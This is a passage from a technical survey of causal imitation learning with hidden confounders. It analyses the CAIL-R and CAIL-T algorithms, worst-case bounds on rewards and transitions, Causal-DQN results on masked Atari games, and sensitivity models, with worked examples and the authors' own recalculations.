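To keep this finite, Ruan and colleagues subtract a penalty taken from Ho and Ermon. For a positive reward r, the penalty is r − ln(1 − e^(−r)), averaged over the expert's visits. It grows without limit both as r gets large and as r approaches zero, so the adversary has to choose rewards between these extremes.

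Now replace r by D = 1 − e^(−r), which always lies between 0 and 1. The gap minus the penalty becomes

Σ ρ(s,x) ln D(s,x) + Σ P(x|s)ρ_π(s,x) ln(1 − D(s,x))

This is the training score of GAIL's classifier, also called the discriminator, with an added weight P(x|s) on the imitator's pairs. Here D is high for pairs that look like the expert's, the reverse of the convention used earlier. The algorithm repeats four steps:

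1. Draw state-action pairs from the demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states it meets and the actions it takes.
3. Adjust the discriminator to raise the score above, giving each of the imitator's pairs the weight P(x|s).
4. Improve the policy with any reinforcement learning method, using −P(x|s) ln(1 − D(s,x)) as the reward.

The expert's pairs need no weight, because the propensity already determines how often they appear in the records. In step 4, the discriminator supplies a candidate reward r and the weight turns it into the reduced reward rP. The policy update is therefore the planning problem described earlier, with a reward that changes each round.

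Step 2 runs a half-trained policy, so it needs a simulator or a real environment where that policy can do no harm. The imitator doesn't have to see rewards during these runs. The method in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) learns from a fixed set of demonstrations instead, but it needs stronger assumptions about the hidden causes, including a known limit on how long their effects last.

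### What the propensity weight does

For a fixed policy, we can find the best discriminator one pair at a time. Each pair contributes ρ(s,x) ln D + P(x|s)ρ_π(s,x) ln(1 − D) to the score. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

D*(s,x) = ρ(s,x) / [ρ(s,x) + P(x|s)ρ_π(s,x)]

Since ρ(s,x) equals P(x|s)ρ(s), the propensity cancels and leaves ρ(s)/[ρ(s) + ρ_π(s,x)]. The best discriminator therefore depends on how often the expert visited the state, but not on how often it took the action there. The propensity comes back in the policy's reward, which is now

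P(x|s) ln[1 + ρ(s)/ρ_π(s,x)]

For a single decision, this is P(x) ln[1 + 1/π(x)], and training settles where all actions earn the same amount. Solving for two actions gives the following shares.

| Expert takes the commoner action | GAIL takes it | CAIL-R takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 58% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.8% |

CAIL-R exaggerates the expert's habits, so the imitator almost never takes actions that the expert takes rarely. Suppose a driver brakes hard on one in ten visits to a state because the road is icy, and the data don't record the ice. The trained imitator would brake hard there about once in 500 visits. This happens because the weight represents a worst case in which an imposed action earns reward only when the expert would have chosen it too.

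In the xor bandit the expert's actions are evenly split, so CAIL-R returns the same 50:50 policy as cloning. In the safe-and-risky problem its policy takes the risk 58% of the time, which raises the guaranteed return only from 0.42 to 0.43. Always taking the risk would guarantee 0.55, but the imitator can identify that policy only if it knows something about the rewards. CAIL-R as published doesn't use such knowledge, because its discriminator can assign any number to any pair and isn't restricted to the reward family on which Theorem 2 depends.

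The weight also makes the method sensitive to errors in the propensities. In their theory, Ruan and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, so the imitator can estimate P(x|s) by counting, but counts are unreliable for rare actions. If the expert takes an action 5% of the time and the records contain 20 visits to the state, there is a 36% chance that the action never appears, which makes its estimated propensity, and therefore its reward, zero. There is also a 26% chance that it appears at least twice, which makes the estimated propensity at least double the true value.

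If the propensity estimate comes from a separate model, the discriminator can partly offset an error in it. When that model estimates a propensity at twice its true value, the imitator's pairs also count double in step 3, which lowers D. If the imitator takes an action in 10% of its visits to a state, and both agents visit that state equally often, the reward for that action then rises by about 50% instead of 100%.

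When speed and distance vary continuously, few states occur twice, so the imitator can't estimate the expert's choices by counting. It has to fit a model of them, and CAIL-R has no step for this. Continuous actions are a bigger problem, because the chance that the expert picks one exact acceleration is zero and the natural bounds therefore widen to the whole range of the reward. A probability density could be used as the weight instead, but the lower bound on the return would no longer justify the results.

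### Why training can't end in a match

GAIL's natural end point is where the two sets of visits agree and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Ruan and colleagues describe CAIL-R similarly, as matching P(x|s)ρ(s) to P(x|s)π(x|s)ρ_π(s) by minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. Our own calculation shows that these two measures can't be equal if the expert takes every action with positive probability.

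Equality at a pair with a positive propensity requires

π(x|s)ρ_π(s) = ρ(s)

With k actions, summing this over the actions gives ρ_π(s) = kρ(s), so the imitator would have to visit every state k times as often as the expert. This is impossible unless k is 1, because each agent's visits total 1/(1 − γ). If the expert never takes some of the actions, the same sum over the remaining ones shows that a match is possible only when the expert only ever takes one action in each state it visits. In that case, every weight on the expert's actions is 1 and cloning already has a full guarantee.

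The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares distributions with the same total, but here the imitator's weighted total is smaller than the expert's. Minimising the score still picks out a policy, but not one that reproduces the expert's visits. In the xor bandit, the best discriminator against the best policy outputs 2/3 for both actions, so a rule that stops training when the output reaches one half would never trigger.

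The training score can't replace ν* either, although Ruan and colleagues use the same symbol for both. Every term in the score is a positive weight times the logarithm of a number below 1, so the score is always negative. If we read it as the ν* of Theorem 2, we would certify every policy in every problem. In the xor bandit, the score is −0.95, but the imitator falls 0.5 short of the expert.

Getting a bound from the score requires adding back the penalty for the true nominal reward. For the bandit's reward of 1, the penalty is 1.46, so the shortfall is at most 1.46 − 0.95, or about 0.50, which is correct. But this calculation requires knowledge of the reward that CAIL-R does not require.

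A trained policy therefore has no certificate until someone states a reward family and computes the worst-case gap. One can run the trained policy, estimate its visits, and maximise Theorem 2's sum over the family for that policy alone, without solving the whole minimax program. A result of zero or less certifies the policy, up to estimation error, regardless of how it was trained.

### The driving simulation

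Ruan and colleagues tested CAIL-R on a simulated car that follows another car. The recorded state includes the speeds of both cars and the distance between them, and the action is to accelerate or slow down. The expert also sees a hidden condition, such as a slippery road, that affects the reward. The reward combines aims such as safety, comfort and efficiency.

They compare CAIL-R with behavioural cloning and GAIL. All three methods learn policies that depend only on the recorded state. CAIL-R differs from GAIL mainly in the propensity weight, which is new, so comparing these two isolates the weight's effect. Earlier causal methods look for a set of recorded variables that removes the confounding, but no such set exists here because the hidden condition affects both the action and the reward at every step.

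Ruan and colleagues plot average return against training time, with means and standard deviations over 100 trajectories. CAIL-R stays above the other two methods, but the size of its advantage is hard to state because the text gives no final returns. The plot's legend lists the three imitators but not the expert, so the test ranks the methods without showing whether any of them drove as well as the expert.

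Variation over 100 trajectories measures how much the return changes from one drive to the next, but not how much the result would change if training were repeated from a different random start. The latter matters for adversarial methods because their training can be unstable.

The advantage might also arise without hidden causes. The weight makes the imitator favour the expert's more common actions. If some of the expert's rare actions were mistakes or noise, leaving them out would raise the return even if everyone could see that the road was dry. Ruan and colleagues do not report two tests that would help here. Repeating the comparison with an expert who ignores the hidden condition would separate this effect from confounding. Varying how strongly the condition influences the driver would also help, because an advantage due to confounding should grow with that influence.

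### The two-state problem again

The other test of CAIL-R uses the earlier worked example with states s0 and s1. Ruan and colleagues report that CAIL-R performed best and that cloning and GAIL failed to match the expert. They plot the returns as bars beside a line for the expert, again without printing the values.

The full table of frequencies lets us calculate which policy minimises CAIL-R's objective, assuming unlimited data, γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either state. The objective is convex in the imitator's visits, so it is lowest where neither action has an advantage in either state under the reward in step 4.

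| Policy | Takes x1 in s0 | Takes x1 in s1 | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone or GAIL | 62% | 58% | 1.63 |
| CAIL-R | 69% | 63% | 1.81 |
| Best guarantee | 100% | 0% | 2.81 |

CAIL-R improves on the clone, which agrees with the order in Ruan and colleagues' plot, but its guarantee is about 0.81 below the expert's return of 2.63. In s1 it moves the wrong way, towards x1, although x0 leads back to the rewarding state more often. This happens because the expert takes x1 there more often than x0, so the weight favours x1. Finding the better policy requires the information that almost all the reward comes from x1 in s0, which CAIL-R's discriminator does not have.

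This doesn't contradict the reported result. The published frequencies determine what the expert earned, but the reward of imposing x1 in s0 could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.88. If that reward is well above 0.50, CAIL-R's policy could match the expert in the simulation even though it isn't guaranteed to. The outcome depends on the rewards the simulation assigns to actions the expert didn't take, which the frequencies don't specify.

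Ruan and colleagues don't report a computed ν* for this problem or for the driving task, so the theorem and the experiments are separate pieces of evidence. The theorem's guarantee is for policies that solve a program with a stated family, whereas the policies that earned good average returns in the experiments came from an algorithm that doesn't use such a family.

### Later work

No one appears to have independently replicated CAIL-R. Ruan and colleagues wrote in May 2024 that they intended to release their code with the final version of the paper, but they do not seem to have done so. A July 2024 mirror of a public repository, *Code for Causal GAIL*, covers two of Ruan's earlier methods, from 2022 and 2023.

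The closest follow-up is *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* by Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), the last of whom is one of CAIL-R's inventors. They describe the existing causal methods, including the CAIL-R paper's, as suitable only for short tasks with few variables. They compare eight algorithms, including the 2023 method Causal GAIL but not CAIL-R, on simulated robots that walk through mazes while hidden winds or tremors disturb them. Causal GAIL uses a known causal diagram to choose which recorded variables the policy may depend on, then trains adversarially without a propensity weight.

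| Task | Expert reaches the goal | Causal GAIL reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6% | 74.1% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9% | 7.3% |
| Humanoid robot, medium maze | 33.8% | 0.0% |

Tagor and colleagues blame the need to learn from fresh runs of the current policy. The robot has to find the whole route by chance before the discriminator can give it useful feedback about the later parts, and in a long maze it rarely does. Their Causal IQ-Learn method reuses stored experience instead, and it reached the goal in 58.9% of runs in the large maze. CAIL-R collects fresh runs as Causal GAIL does, so it probably has the same weakness. Its weight could make the problem worse by shrinking the feedback wherever the expert divides its choices among many actions, though nobody seems to have tested this.

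*CILBench*, an earlier, unfinished benchmark by the same group (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim), also includes Causal GAIL but not CAIL-R. It notes that researchers have mostly evaluated causal imitation on small discrete problems and simplified driving, which fairly describes CAIL-R's two tests.

The maze results also show that an average return can be misleading. In the large maze, on a scale where the worst method scores 0, Causal GAIL's return was about two thirds of the expert's, even though it reached the goal about one eighth as often. The driving results include only the average of a reward that mixes safety with comfort and efficiency, so we can't tell from a higher curve whether the car had fewer collisions.

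## When the hidden cause also affects what happens next

The guarantees so far relied on the imitator knowing where its actions would lead, but with some hidden causes it no longer knows this. For example, a driver who sees ice brakes early, and the ice also affects the distance to the next car a moment later. Then the frequency T̃(s,x,s′) with which the car moved from "near" to "far" after the driver chose to brake can differ from the probability T(s,x,s′) of that move when someone imposes braking.

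### Bounds on the next state

The reasoning is the same as for rewards, since x could have led anywhere on the visits when the expert chose something else. Ruan and colleagues therefore use

T̃(s,x,s′)P(x|s) ≤ T(s,x,s′) ≤ T̃(s,x,s′)P(x|s) + 1 − P(x|s)

Bareinboim and colleagues apply the natural bounds in the same way to problems where the next state can depend on the whole history of states and actions.

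Unlike rewards, the probabilities of the possible next states must add up to 1. Their lower bounds add up to P(x|s), which leaves 1 − P(x|s) to distribute. To build the worst case, Ruan and colleagues give every next state its minimum probability and assign the remainder to the state with the lowest value (the expected return from that state onward).

They illustrate this with two next states, worth 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose also that the expert takes the action half the time, and that when the expert takes it, the better state follows with probability 0.6.

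| Next state | Value | Nominal probability | Minimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Worse | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The expected next value falls from 0.56 to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. This is the average of the nominal expectation, 0.56, and the lowest value, 0.2, with weights P(x|s) and 1 − P(x|s). If the remaining probability went to the better state instead, the expected value would be 0.68.

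Over many steps the construction looks circular, because assigning the remainder depends on which state has the lowest value, and that depends on the transitions. We can start from any guess at the values, assign the remainder, recompute the values and repeat. Each round multiplies the error by at most the discount factor, so the values converge.

### One environment in which every policy fails

Theorem 1 in Ruan and colleagues covers the case where a hidden cause may affect both the reward and the next state. According to the theorem, if every combination of state, action and reward has a positive probability in the records, there is an environment that produces exactly these records and in which every policy earns less than the expert from every state.

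The proof works backwards from the last step, where only the reward matters and the imitator's shortfall is the one already derived for a single decision.

For earlier steps, suppose the imitator falls short of the expert from every state at step t + 1. At step t it loses some immediate reward for the same reason as before. It also reaches good states less often than the expert, because the worst case puts the unassigned probability on the worst state. Even if it reached each state as often as the expert, it would earn less from there on. None of these losses offsets another, so the imitator falls short at step t too.

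Ruan and colleagues also work through a task with two steps and two actions. The imitator's expected second reward is a weighted average of two amounts, one for each possible first action. Both amounts are below the expert's expected second reward, so no mixture of the two actions can match it.

Theorem 1 proves that there is an environment in which every policy fails. This is stronger than proving that each policy fails in some environment, because then an imitator might still be able to find out which environment it was in and switch policies. Exploring or randomising can't help in the environment from Theorem 1, because even an imitator that knew it was there would have no policy that matched the expert.

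One environment can work against all policies only if the "worst state" is the same for all of them. If we ranked states by the imitator's returns, the worst state could change with the policy. We can avoid this by ranking them by the expert's returns, which are the same in every environment that fits the records. We can then write the result as a formula that also covers tasks with no last step.

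Let E(s) be the expert's return from s, and let E_min be the lowest such return. Take an environment where an imposed action has its recorded effects if it matches what the expert would have done. Otherwise it earns 0 and leads to the state with return E_min. The expert always matches itself, so the records are unchanged. On each visit to s, the imitator falls further behind by

Σ_x P(x|s) [1 − π(x|s)] { R̃(s,x) + γ[Σ_{s′} T̃(s,x,s′)E(s′) − E_min] }

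The factor P(x|s)[1 − π(x|s)] is the chance that the expert would choose x and the imitator chooses something else. The braces contain the resulting loss, which is the reward of x plus the difference in value between the state x would have led to and the worst state. The reward is positive by assumption and the difference can't be negative, so with two or more actions the total is positive in every state and for every policy.

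At the last step, the imitator's shortfall comes from reward confounding alone, but earlier in the task confounded transitions also matter. When only the reward was confounded, an imitator could sometimes make up its shortfall by steering towards states where the expert received more reward. In the environment of Theorem 1, steering is unreliable because any departure from the expert's choice leads to the worst state.

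### When only the next state is confounded

Suppose now that the hidden cause affects the next state but not the reward. Imposing an action then earns its nominal reward, so R equals R̃, and the uncertainty is all in the imitator's visits. Ruan and colleagues handle this case in Theorem 3. Write 𝒯 for the set of transition functions within the bounds, and ρ_π(s;T) for the policy's discounted visits when the transitions are T. The program is

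ν* = min_π max_{R∈𝓡} max_{T∈𝒯} Σ_{s,x} R(s,x) [P(x|s)ρ(s) − π(x|s)ρ_π(s;T)]

If the reward family 𝓡 contains the true reward and ν* ≤ 0, the policy that attains ν* earns at least as much as the expert. The argument is the same as for Theorem 2, except that the candidates now also include the true transitions.

A constant reward does no harm here, unlike when the rewards are confounded. An imposed action earns the full constant c, so the expert and the imitator both collect c/(1 − γ) whichever states they visit, and the gap between their returns is zero.

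A reward that depends on the state but not on the action does cause a gap. We can see this by adapting the formula above. In an environment where mismatches lead to the worst state but still earn their nominal reward, the imitator falls behind on each visit by

Σ_x [P(x|s) − π(x|s)] R(s,x) + γ Σ_x P(x|s) [1 − π(x|s)] [Σ_{s′} T̃(s,x,s′)E(s′) − E_min]

The first sum is the immediate reward the imitator gives up, and it is negative if the imitator picks actions with higher immediate reward than the expert's. If all actions in a state give the same reward, this sum is zero. The second sum is positive if the states differ in value, the expert sometimes takes each action, and every action can lead to every state. States differ in value whenever their rewards differ, so ν* is positive under these conditions.

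Rewards like this are common, such as one that is higher when the car in front is far away than when it is near. An imitator that can't exclude them has no guarantee, so Theorem 3 also requires a carefully restricted family. The restrictions must specify which actions give more reward than others, because the imitator can make up for ending up in worse states only by picking those actions.

We can compare the cases on a single set of records using the two-state problem with states s0 and s1. We calculated the next table ourselves, with γ = 0.9, an equal chance of starting in either state, and a known nominal reward. The expert's return is 2.63 in every row.

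| What the hidden cause may affect | Best guaranteed return | ν* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.54 | −1.91 |
| The reward | 2.81 | −0.18 |
| The next state | 2.57 | 0.06 |
| Both | 1.59 | 1.04 |

When the next state may be confounded, a different policy has the best guarantee. The cautious imitator's aim in s1 is to return to s0, so it chooses x1, whose minimum probability of returning is 0.297, against 0.286 for x0. In the records, x0 leads to s0 at a clearly higher rate than x1 does, but the expert takes x1 more often, which makes x1's minimum slightly higher.

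The third row also depends on the discount factor γ. By always taking x1, the imitator gains about 0.31 over the expert on each visit to s0 but reaches worse next states. With γ = 0.8, those later states matter less, and the best guarantee is 1.37, compared with the expert's 1.31. The imitator is therefore guaranteed to match the expert at γ = 0.8 but not at 0.9.

### The algorithm for confounded transitions

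Ruan and colleagues turn Theorem 3 into an algorithm called CAIL-T. Like CAIL-R, it trains a policy against a discriminator, but the policy acts in a model with the worst-case transitions described above, both when it produces examples for the discriminator and when it improves through reinforcement learning. Because the rewards are not confounded, CAIL-T doesn't weight the imitator's pairs by the propensity.

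Finding the lowest-value state for this model requires rewards, but none were recorded. In the objective, transitions are chosen to lower the policy's performance under the discriminator's current scores, so the state values must be computed from those scores. The worst state can therefore change from one round to the next. Ruan and colleagues describe their procedure for finding it as a heuristic.

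CAIL-T does its runs in a model built from the records, so it can train without trying half-finished policies on real patients or roads. But it needs an estimate of how often each action led to each next state. For a task with camera images, a learned model would have to supply that estimate, and the bounds do not cover that model's errors.

As with CAIL-R, nothing restricts the discriminator to a reward family, so a trained policy still needs a separate calculation of its worst-case gap.

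### A thousand random environments

To test Theorem 1, Ruan and colleagues sampled 1,000 random problems with two states, two actions and rewards of 0 or 1, in which the hidden cause affected both the reward and the next state. The imitator earned less than the expert in every problem, and the gap was rarely as small as about 0.5.

For one of the problems, they print the frequencies and report that their method fell 1.9019 short of the expert but did better than cloning and GAIL. They don't state the discount factor. If we assume it is 0.9 and that the two starting states are equally likely, the frequencies give the following returns.

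| Policy and environment | Return |
|---|---|
| Expert | 4.06 |
| Best guaranteed policy, least favourable environment | 2.16 |
| Clone, least favourable environment | 2.01 |
| Best guaranteed policy, most favourable environment | 6.36 |

The first two rows differ by 1.901, which matches the published gap up to rounding. The published figure therefore appears to come from the worst-case environment built from the sampled frequencies, not the environment originally sampled. If all 1,000 gaps were calculated this way, the theorem already implies that every one is negative. In that case, the experiment checks the calculation but doesn't measure how often hidden causes stop imitators from matching experts.

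In the last row, the records are equally consistent with an environment in which the same policy beats the expert by 2.3. Ruan and colleagues call this setting "inimitable", which is accurate if it means that no policy can have a guarantee. It doesn't mean that an imitator will do worse in practice.

Scoring imitators in randomly sampled environments would show how they do in typical cases, at least for that way of sampling. It couldn't confirm or refute Theorem 1, because the theorem requires only one bad environment for each set of records, and the proof supplies it.

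### Hospital records

Ruan and colleagues tested CAIL-T on intensive care records from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of the database Benac and colleagues used. The state summarises the patient's health, for example whether the heart rate has been high for a long time. The action is whether to give a medicine, and the reward represents the doctor's aims, such as keeping the patient alive. Their examples of hidden causes include the patient's socioeconomic status and the caregiver's experience. They report that CAIL-T had the highest return, and that cloning and inverse reinforcement learning failed to match the doctors.

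The patients are real, but the returns are simulated because nobody treated patients according to the learned policies. The simulation has to specify what would have happened if a patient had received a treatment that the doctor didn't choose. The records don't determine those outcomes, and Ruan and colleagues don't explain how they chose them. If they used the worst-case model, CAIL-T had an advantage, because it was trained on the model used to score it. The result supports a ranking of the methods within the simulation, but it can't show which policy would keep more patients alive.

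The example also fits the theory's assumptions poorly. The theory assumes that the hidden cause is drawn afresh at every step, but a patient's socioeconomic status stays the same all week. The theory also assumes that the hidden cause doesn't directly affect the reward. But if the reward is survival, a more experienced caregiver might well improve it in ways the recorded heart rate doesn't capture.

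A clinical trial makes a better test, because random assignment lets researchers measure what a treatment does when someone imposes it. *Towards Safe Policy Learning Under Partial Identifiability* (Joshi, 2024) uses bounds on treatment effects to train a policy that should do at least as well as the one in use. It evaluates the policy on a large trial and on synthetic data. The method uses recorded outcomes, which demonstrations usually lack.

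### Bounding returns when the rewards are recorded

If the records include rewards, the imitator doesn't need a reward family and can bound the return of any policy directly. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues developed worst-case bounds of this kind in 2020. Zhang and Bareinboim count that work among the methods that need extra assumptions about the environment or a fixed number of decisions. Their own bounds need neither. For rewards between a and b, the lower bound V on a policy's return from each state satisfies

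V(s) = Σ_x P(x|s) { π(x|s) [R̃(s,x) + γ Σ_{s′} T̃(s,x,s′)V(s′)] + [1 − π(x|s)] [a + γ min_{s′} V(s′)] }

When the policy and the expert agree, the policy gets what the records show. When they disagree, it gets the lowest possible reward and moves to the worst state. Replacing a with b and the minimum with the maximum gives the upper bound. Zhang and Bareinboim show that the bounds are sharp. (Their appendix prints b in several places in the proof of the lower bound where a is meant. The theorem itself is correct.)

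The bounds can be wide. In the printed random problem, returns can range from 0 to 10, and the policy with the best guarantee has a return between 2.16 and 6.36. That interval covers about 40% of the range, which is roughly the share of visits on which the policy disagrees with the expert.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, also plan for the worst transitions within a set of bounds, but they assume that the effects of imposed actions are already known. They ask what would have happened in one past case, such as one patient's treatment, if the actions had been different. Many causal models imply the same effects of actions but different answers to that question. So even an imitator that knew T perfectly would get intervals rather than single values when explaining how a specific drive could have gone better.

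#### Learning the bounds from samples

Using their equation directly requires estimating the propensities, rewards and transitions first. Zhang and Bareinboim avoid this by adapting temporal-difference learning, which adjusts a state's estimated value after each recorded step. If the expert took an action that the target policy takes with probability 0.7, their method, C-TD(λ), moves the estimate towards 0.7 times the sum of the recorded reward and the next state's discounted value, plus 0.3 times the worst case. It never calculates the propensities, P(x|s), because the expert's actions already appear in the records with the right frequencies.

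The method also keeps an eligibility trace, a decaying record of recently visited states, so that each new reward also updates the estimates for earlier states. The trace decays faster when the policy is unlikely to take the recorded actions. A second version, C-TB(λ), bounds the value of each action in each state. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that both versions converge to the correct bounds if they apply updates at the end of each episode and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

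The methods are tested on a grid where the agent tries to reach a goal while wind pushes it around. The expert observes the wind and chooses its moves accordingly, but the records contain only positions, moves and rewards. In the terms used above, the reward depends on the state, and is −1 everywhere except at the goal, where it is 0. Policies can still differ in total reward because the task ends at the goal, so slower routes accumulate more penalties.

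With 50,000 recorded samples, the bounds contained the target policy's true value, while three standard methods, including ordinary eligibility traces, gave clearly wrong values. The bounds also contained the true value in a second test, where the expert always followed one fixed route, so the records lacked many of the moves the target policy would make. Both tests used this small grid, where the true values are known.

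#### Atari games with part of the screen hidden

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* extends the lower bound from evaluating a given policy to finding a good one, in tasks with images. Its algorithm, Causal-DQN, builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), which trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the screen. After each recorded step, an ordinary DQN updates only its estimate for the action the demonstrator took. Causal-DQN also moves its estimates for all the other actions towards the worst case, which is the lowest reward followed by the worst state. It can't search all possible screens for the worst state, so it samples some at random and uses the one with the lowest estimated value.

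The tests use 12 Atari games. A trained demonstrator sees the whole screen, while the learner sees a version with parts masked. In Pong, the mask hides the built-in opponent. The demonstrator hits the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre look better in the records than they are. Causal-DQN learned to place the ball in the corners, where the opponent couldn't return it.

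The next table gives scores for five of the games, averaged over five training runs. The last row gives the scores rescaled so that random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1.

| Game | Demonstrator | DQN, own masked play | DQN, demonstrator's records | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 288.8 | 752.0 | 7,327.2 |
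| RoadRunner | 16,560.6 | 1,154.0 | 1,168.0 | 27,414.0 |
| Seaquest | 1,412.4 | 237.2 | 281.6 | 980.0 |
| Mean of all 12, rescaled | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in 7 of the 12 games. A DQN with a memory for earlier frames, trained on the same records, averaged only 0.09. These scores are stronger evidence than the hospital simulation because they come from playing the masked games and don't depend on an assumption about what untried actions would have done.

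The tests favoured Causal-DQN in several ways. Every method had one million steps, but the DQN that learned from its own play usually began to improve only after about three million, so part of Causal-DQN's advantage is speed. The experimenters also hid only parts of the screen that the demonstrator looked at but that a player doesn't need in order to win. Unlike the xor bandit, these games therefore had a good policy that used only the visible part.

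Pessimism about untried actions can also help when there is no confounder. A DQN trained on someone else's recorded play may overestimate actions that rarely appear in it, and nothing in the data corrects the error. Causal-DQN lowers those estimates, so it is unclear from the scores alone how much of its gain came from handling the hidden part of the screen. An opponent's position carries over from one frame to the next, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these games, even though the method did well in them.

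Upper bounds also have a use when the learner can practise in the real environment. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping (2026)* derives an upper bound on the best achievable return from each state by assuming that an untried action earns the highest reward and leads to the best state. It then turns the bound into a shaping bonus to help the learner. A loose bound is less dangerous here than in a guarantee, because potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, though a poor bonus may mean the learner needs more practice.

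## Assumptions that narrow the bounds or make them unnecessary

The natural bounds are wide because they allow for every possible hidden cause, including one that makes an action worthless whenever the expert avoids it. People who know a task can often rule out some of these causes. They may know roughly how strongly the expert reacted to unrecorded information, which variables affect which, or how long a hidden cause lasts. They may also be able to let the imitator practise in the environment.

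### Limiting how much the expert relied on hidden information

Suppose a driver brakes on half of the recorded visits to a state. The record omits the tail light of the car in front, and the driver brakes two thirds of the time when it is on and one third of the time when it is off. The light influences the driver without settling what the driver does. The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, limits this kind of influence. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use it in the form

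1/Γ ≤ odds(x|s,u) / odds(x|s) ≤ Γ

for every state, action and value of the hidden cause. The odds of an action are the probability of taking it divided by the probability of not taking it. For the driver, the odds of braking are 1 overall, 2 when the light is on and 1/2 when it is off, so the model holds with Γ = 2. If Γ is 1, the hidden cause has no effect on the choice, and R equals R̃.

To turn this into a limit on the reward, we reweight the records. The recorded cases of x contain too many of the circumstances in which the expert favoured x. Giving each case the weight P(x|s)/P(x|s,u) corrects the imbalance, and the weighted average reward is then R(s,x). We don't know the weights, but the sensitivity model confines them. With e standing for P(x|s), they lie between e + (1 − e)/Γ and e + Γ(1 − e). (Kallus and Zhou give the equivalent limits on 1/P(x|s,u), but with the labels for the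 lower and upper limit swapped.)

The rest is our own calculation, for a reward that is either 0 or 1. Let p be the nominal reward, which is the share of recorded cases of x with a reward of 1. Let w₁ be the average weight of those cases and w₀ the average weight of the others. The weights average 1 overall, so pw₁ + (1 − p)w₀ = 1, and R is pw₁. The worst case makes w₁ as small as possible. It can't fall below the lower limit on the weights, and it also can't fall so far that w₀ would have to exceed the upper limit. Together these give

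R ≥ max{ p[e + (1 − e)/Γ], 1 − (1 − p)[e + Γ(1 − e)] }

For an action with a nominal reward of 0.8 that the expert takes half the time, the bound falls as Γ grows:

| Γ | Chance of the action, given the hidden cause | Lower bound on R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 0.70 |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9% to 91% | 0.44 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 0.40 |

The last row is the natural bound.

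With a finite Γ, an imitator can reach conclusions that the natural bounds never allow. Suppose an expert takes actions A and B half the time each, with nominal rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, and so earns 0.6 on average. If Γ is 2, imposing A earns at least 0.85 and imposing B earns at most 0.45. The imitator can then conclude that A is better than B and that always playing A beats the expert, even though there is only one decision. Both conclusions hold for any Γ below 7, the value at which A's lower bound and B's upper bound meet at 0.6.

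Γ can't be estimated from the records, because they show only how often the expert took each action overall. It can be easier to start from the value of Γ at which a conclusion fails. At Γ = 7, hidden information could move the expert's chance of choosing A anywhere from 12.5% to 87.5%, and someone who knows the expert can judge whether they responded that strongly to it.

A limit on Γ doesn't remove the need for a restricted reward family. If both actions have a nominal reward of 0.5, the expert earns 0.5, while the imitator is guaranteed 0.375 with Γ = 2 and 0.25 with no limit. If the imitator can't exclude this case, ν* is still positive.

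The model fails when the expert's hidden information determines its action. In the xor bandit, the odds of an action given the coin are either zero or infinite, so no finite Γ is large enough. If we assume a finite Γ anyway, the nominal reward of 1 makes the second term of the bound equal to 1 however large Γ is, and the formula implies that an imposed action earns 1, twice the true figure. This happens because a finite Γ means that the expert sometimes takes each action under every hidden circumstance, so an action that never failed in the records must work in all of them.

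Assuming a moderately large Γ is therefore less cautious than it seems when the expert nearly always succeeds. With a nominal reward of 0.99 and a propensity of 0.5, Γ = 10 gives a lower bound of 0.945, while the natural lower bound is 0.495.

Kallus and Zhou apply the model to tasks that go on indefinitely and bound a policy's long-run average reward. In these tasks, the hidden cause affects the next state, and the reward depends on the recorded state. They assume that earlier actions don't influence the hidden cause, because otherwise the bounds might have to be "exponentially conservative". Formally, the ratio of the new policy's visits to the expert's visits in each state must be the same for every value of the hidden cause.

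This holds if the cause is new at every step. It can fail if the cause stays fixed for each person, as socioeconomic status might, although Kallus and Zhou say that it holds in that case too. For example, suppose cautious drivers spend 90% of their time far from the car in front and hurried drivers spend 10%, while a policy that ignores temperament spends 50%. The ratio of the policy's share to the drivers' share is then 0.56 for cautious drivers and 5 for hurried ones.

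The bounds are also hard to compute. Checking whether a candidate set of visits fits the data is a linear program, but finding the extreme values is a non-convex problem. Kallus and Zhou solve it approximately by gradient descent, and if the search stops short of the true extremes, the interval is too narrow. They tested the method on a small grid world.

### Reading a causal diagram

A causal diagram shows which variables directly affect which, but not how strongly. A single-headed arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and a double-headed arrow marks a hidden common cause. Zhang and colleagues use these diagrams to decide whether an imitator can safely copy the expert, and which recorded variables it should use.

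The imitation backdoor condition applies to the causal diagram after the arrows leaving the action X are deleted. Any path that still connects X to the reward Y relates them in some way other than X causing Y. A set Z of recorded variables satisfies the condition if the imitator can observe them before it acts and they block every remaining path. A variable in Z blocks a path if it is a link in a causal chain or a common cause on that path. A common effect of two variables on the path also blocks it, as long as neither that effect nor anything it influences is in Z.

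If such a set exists, the imitator matches the expert by setting π(x|z) = P(x|z). Zhang and colleagues prove that the condition is also necessary. Without such a set, no policy computed from the records matches the expert in every environment that fits the diagram. The proof that copying works is short:

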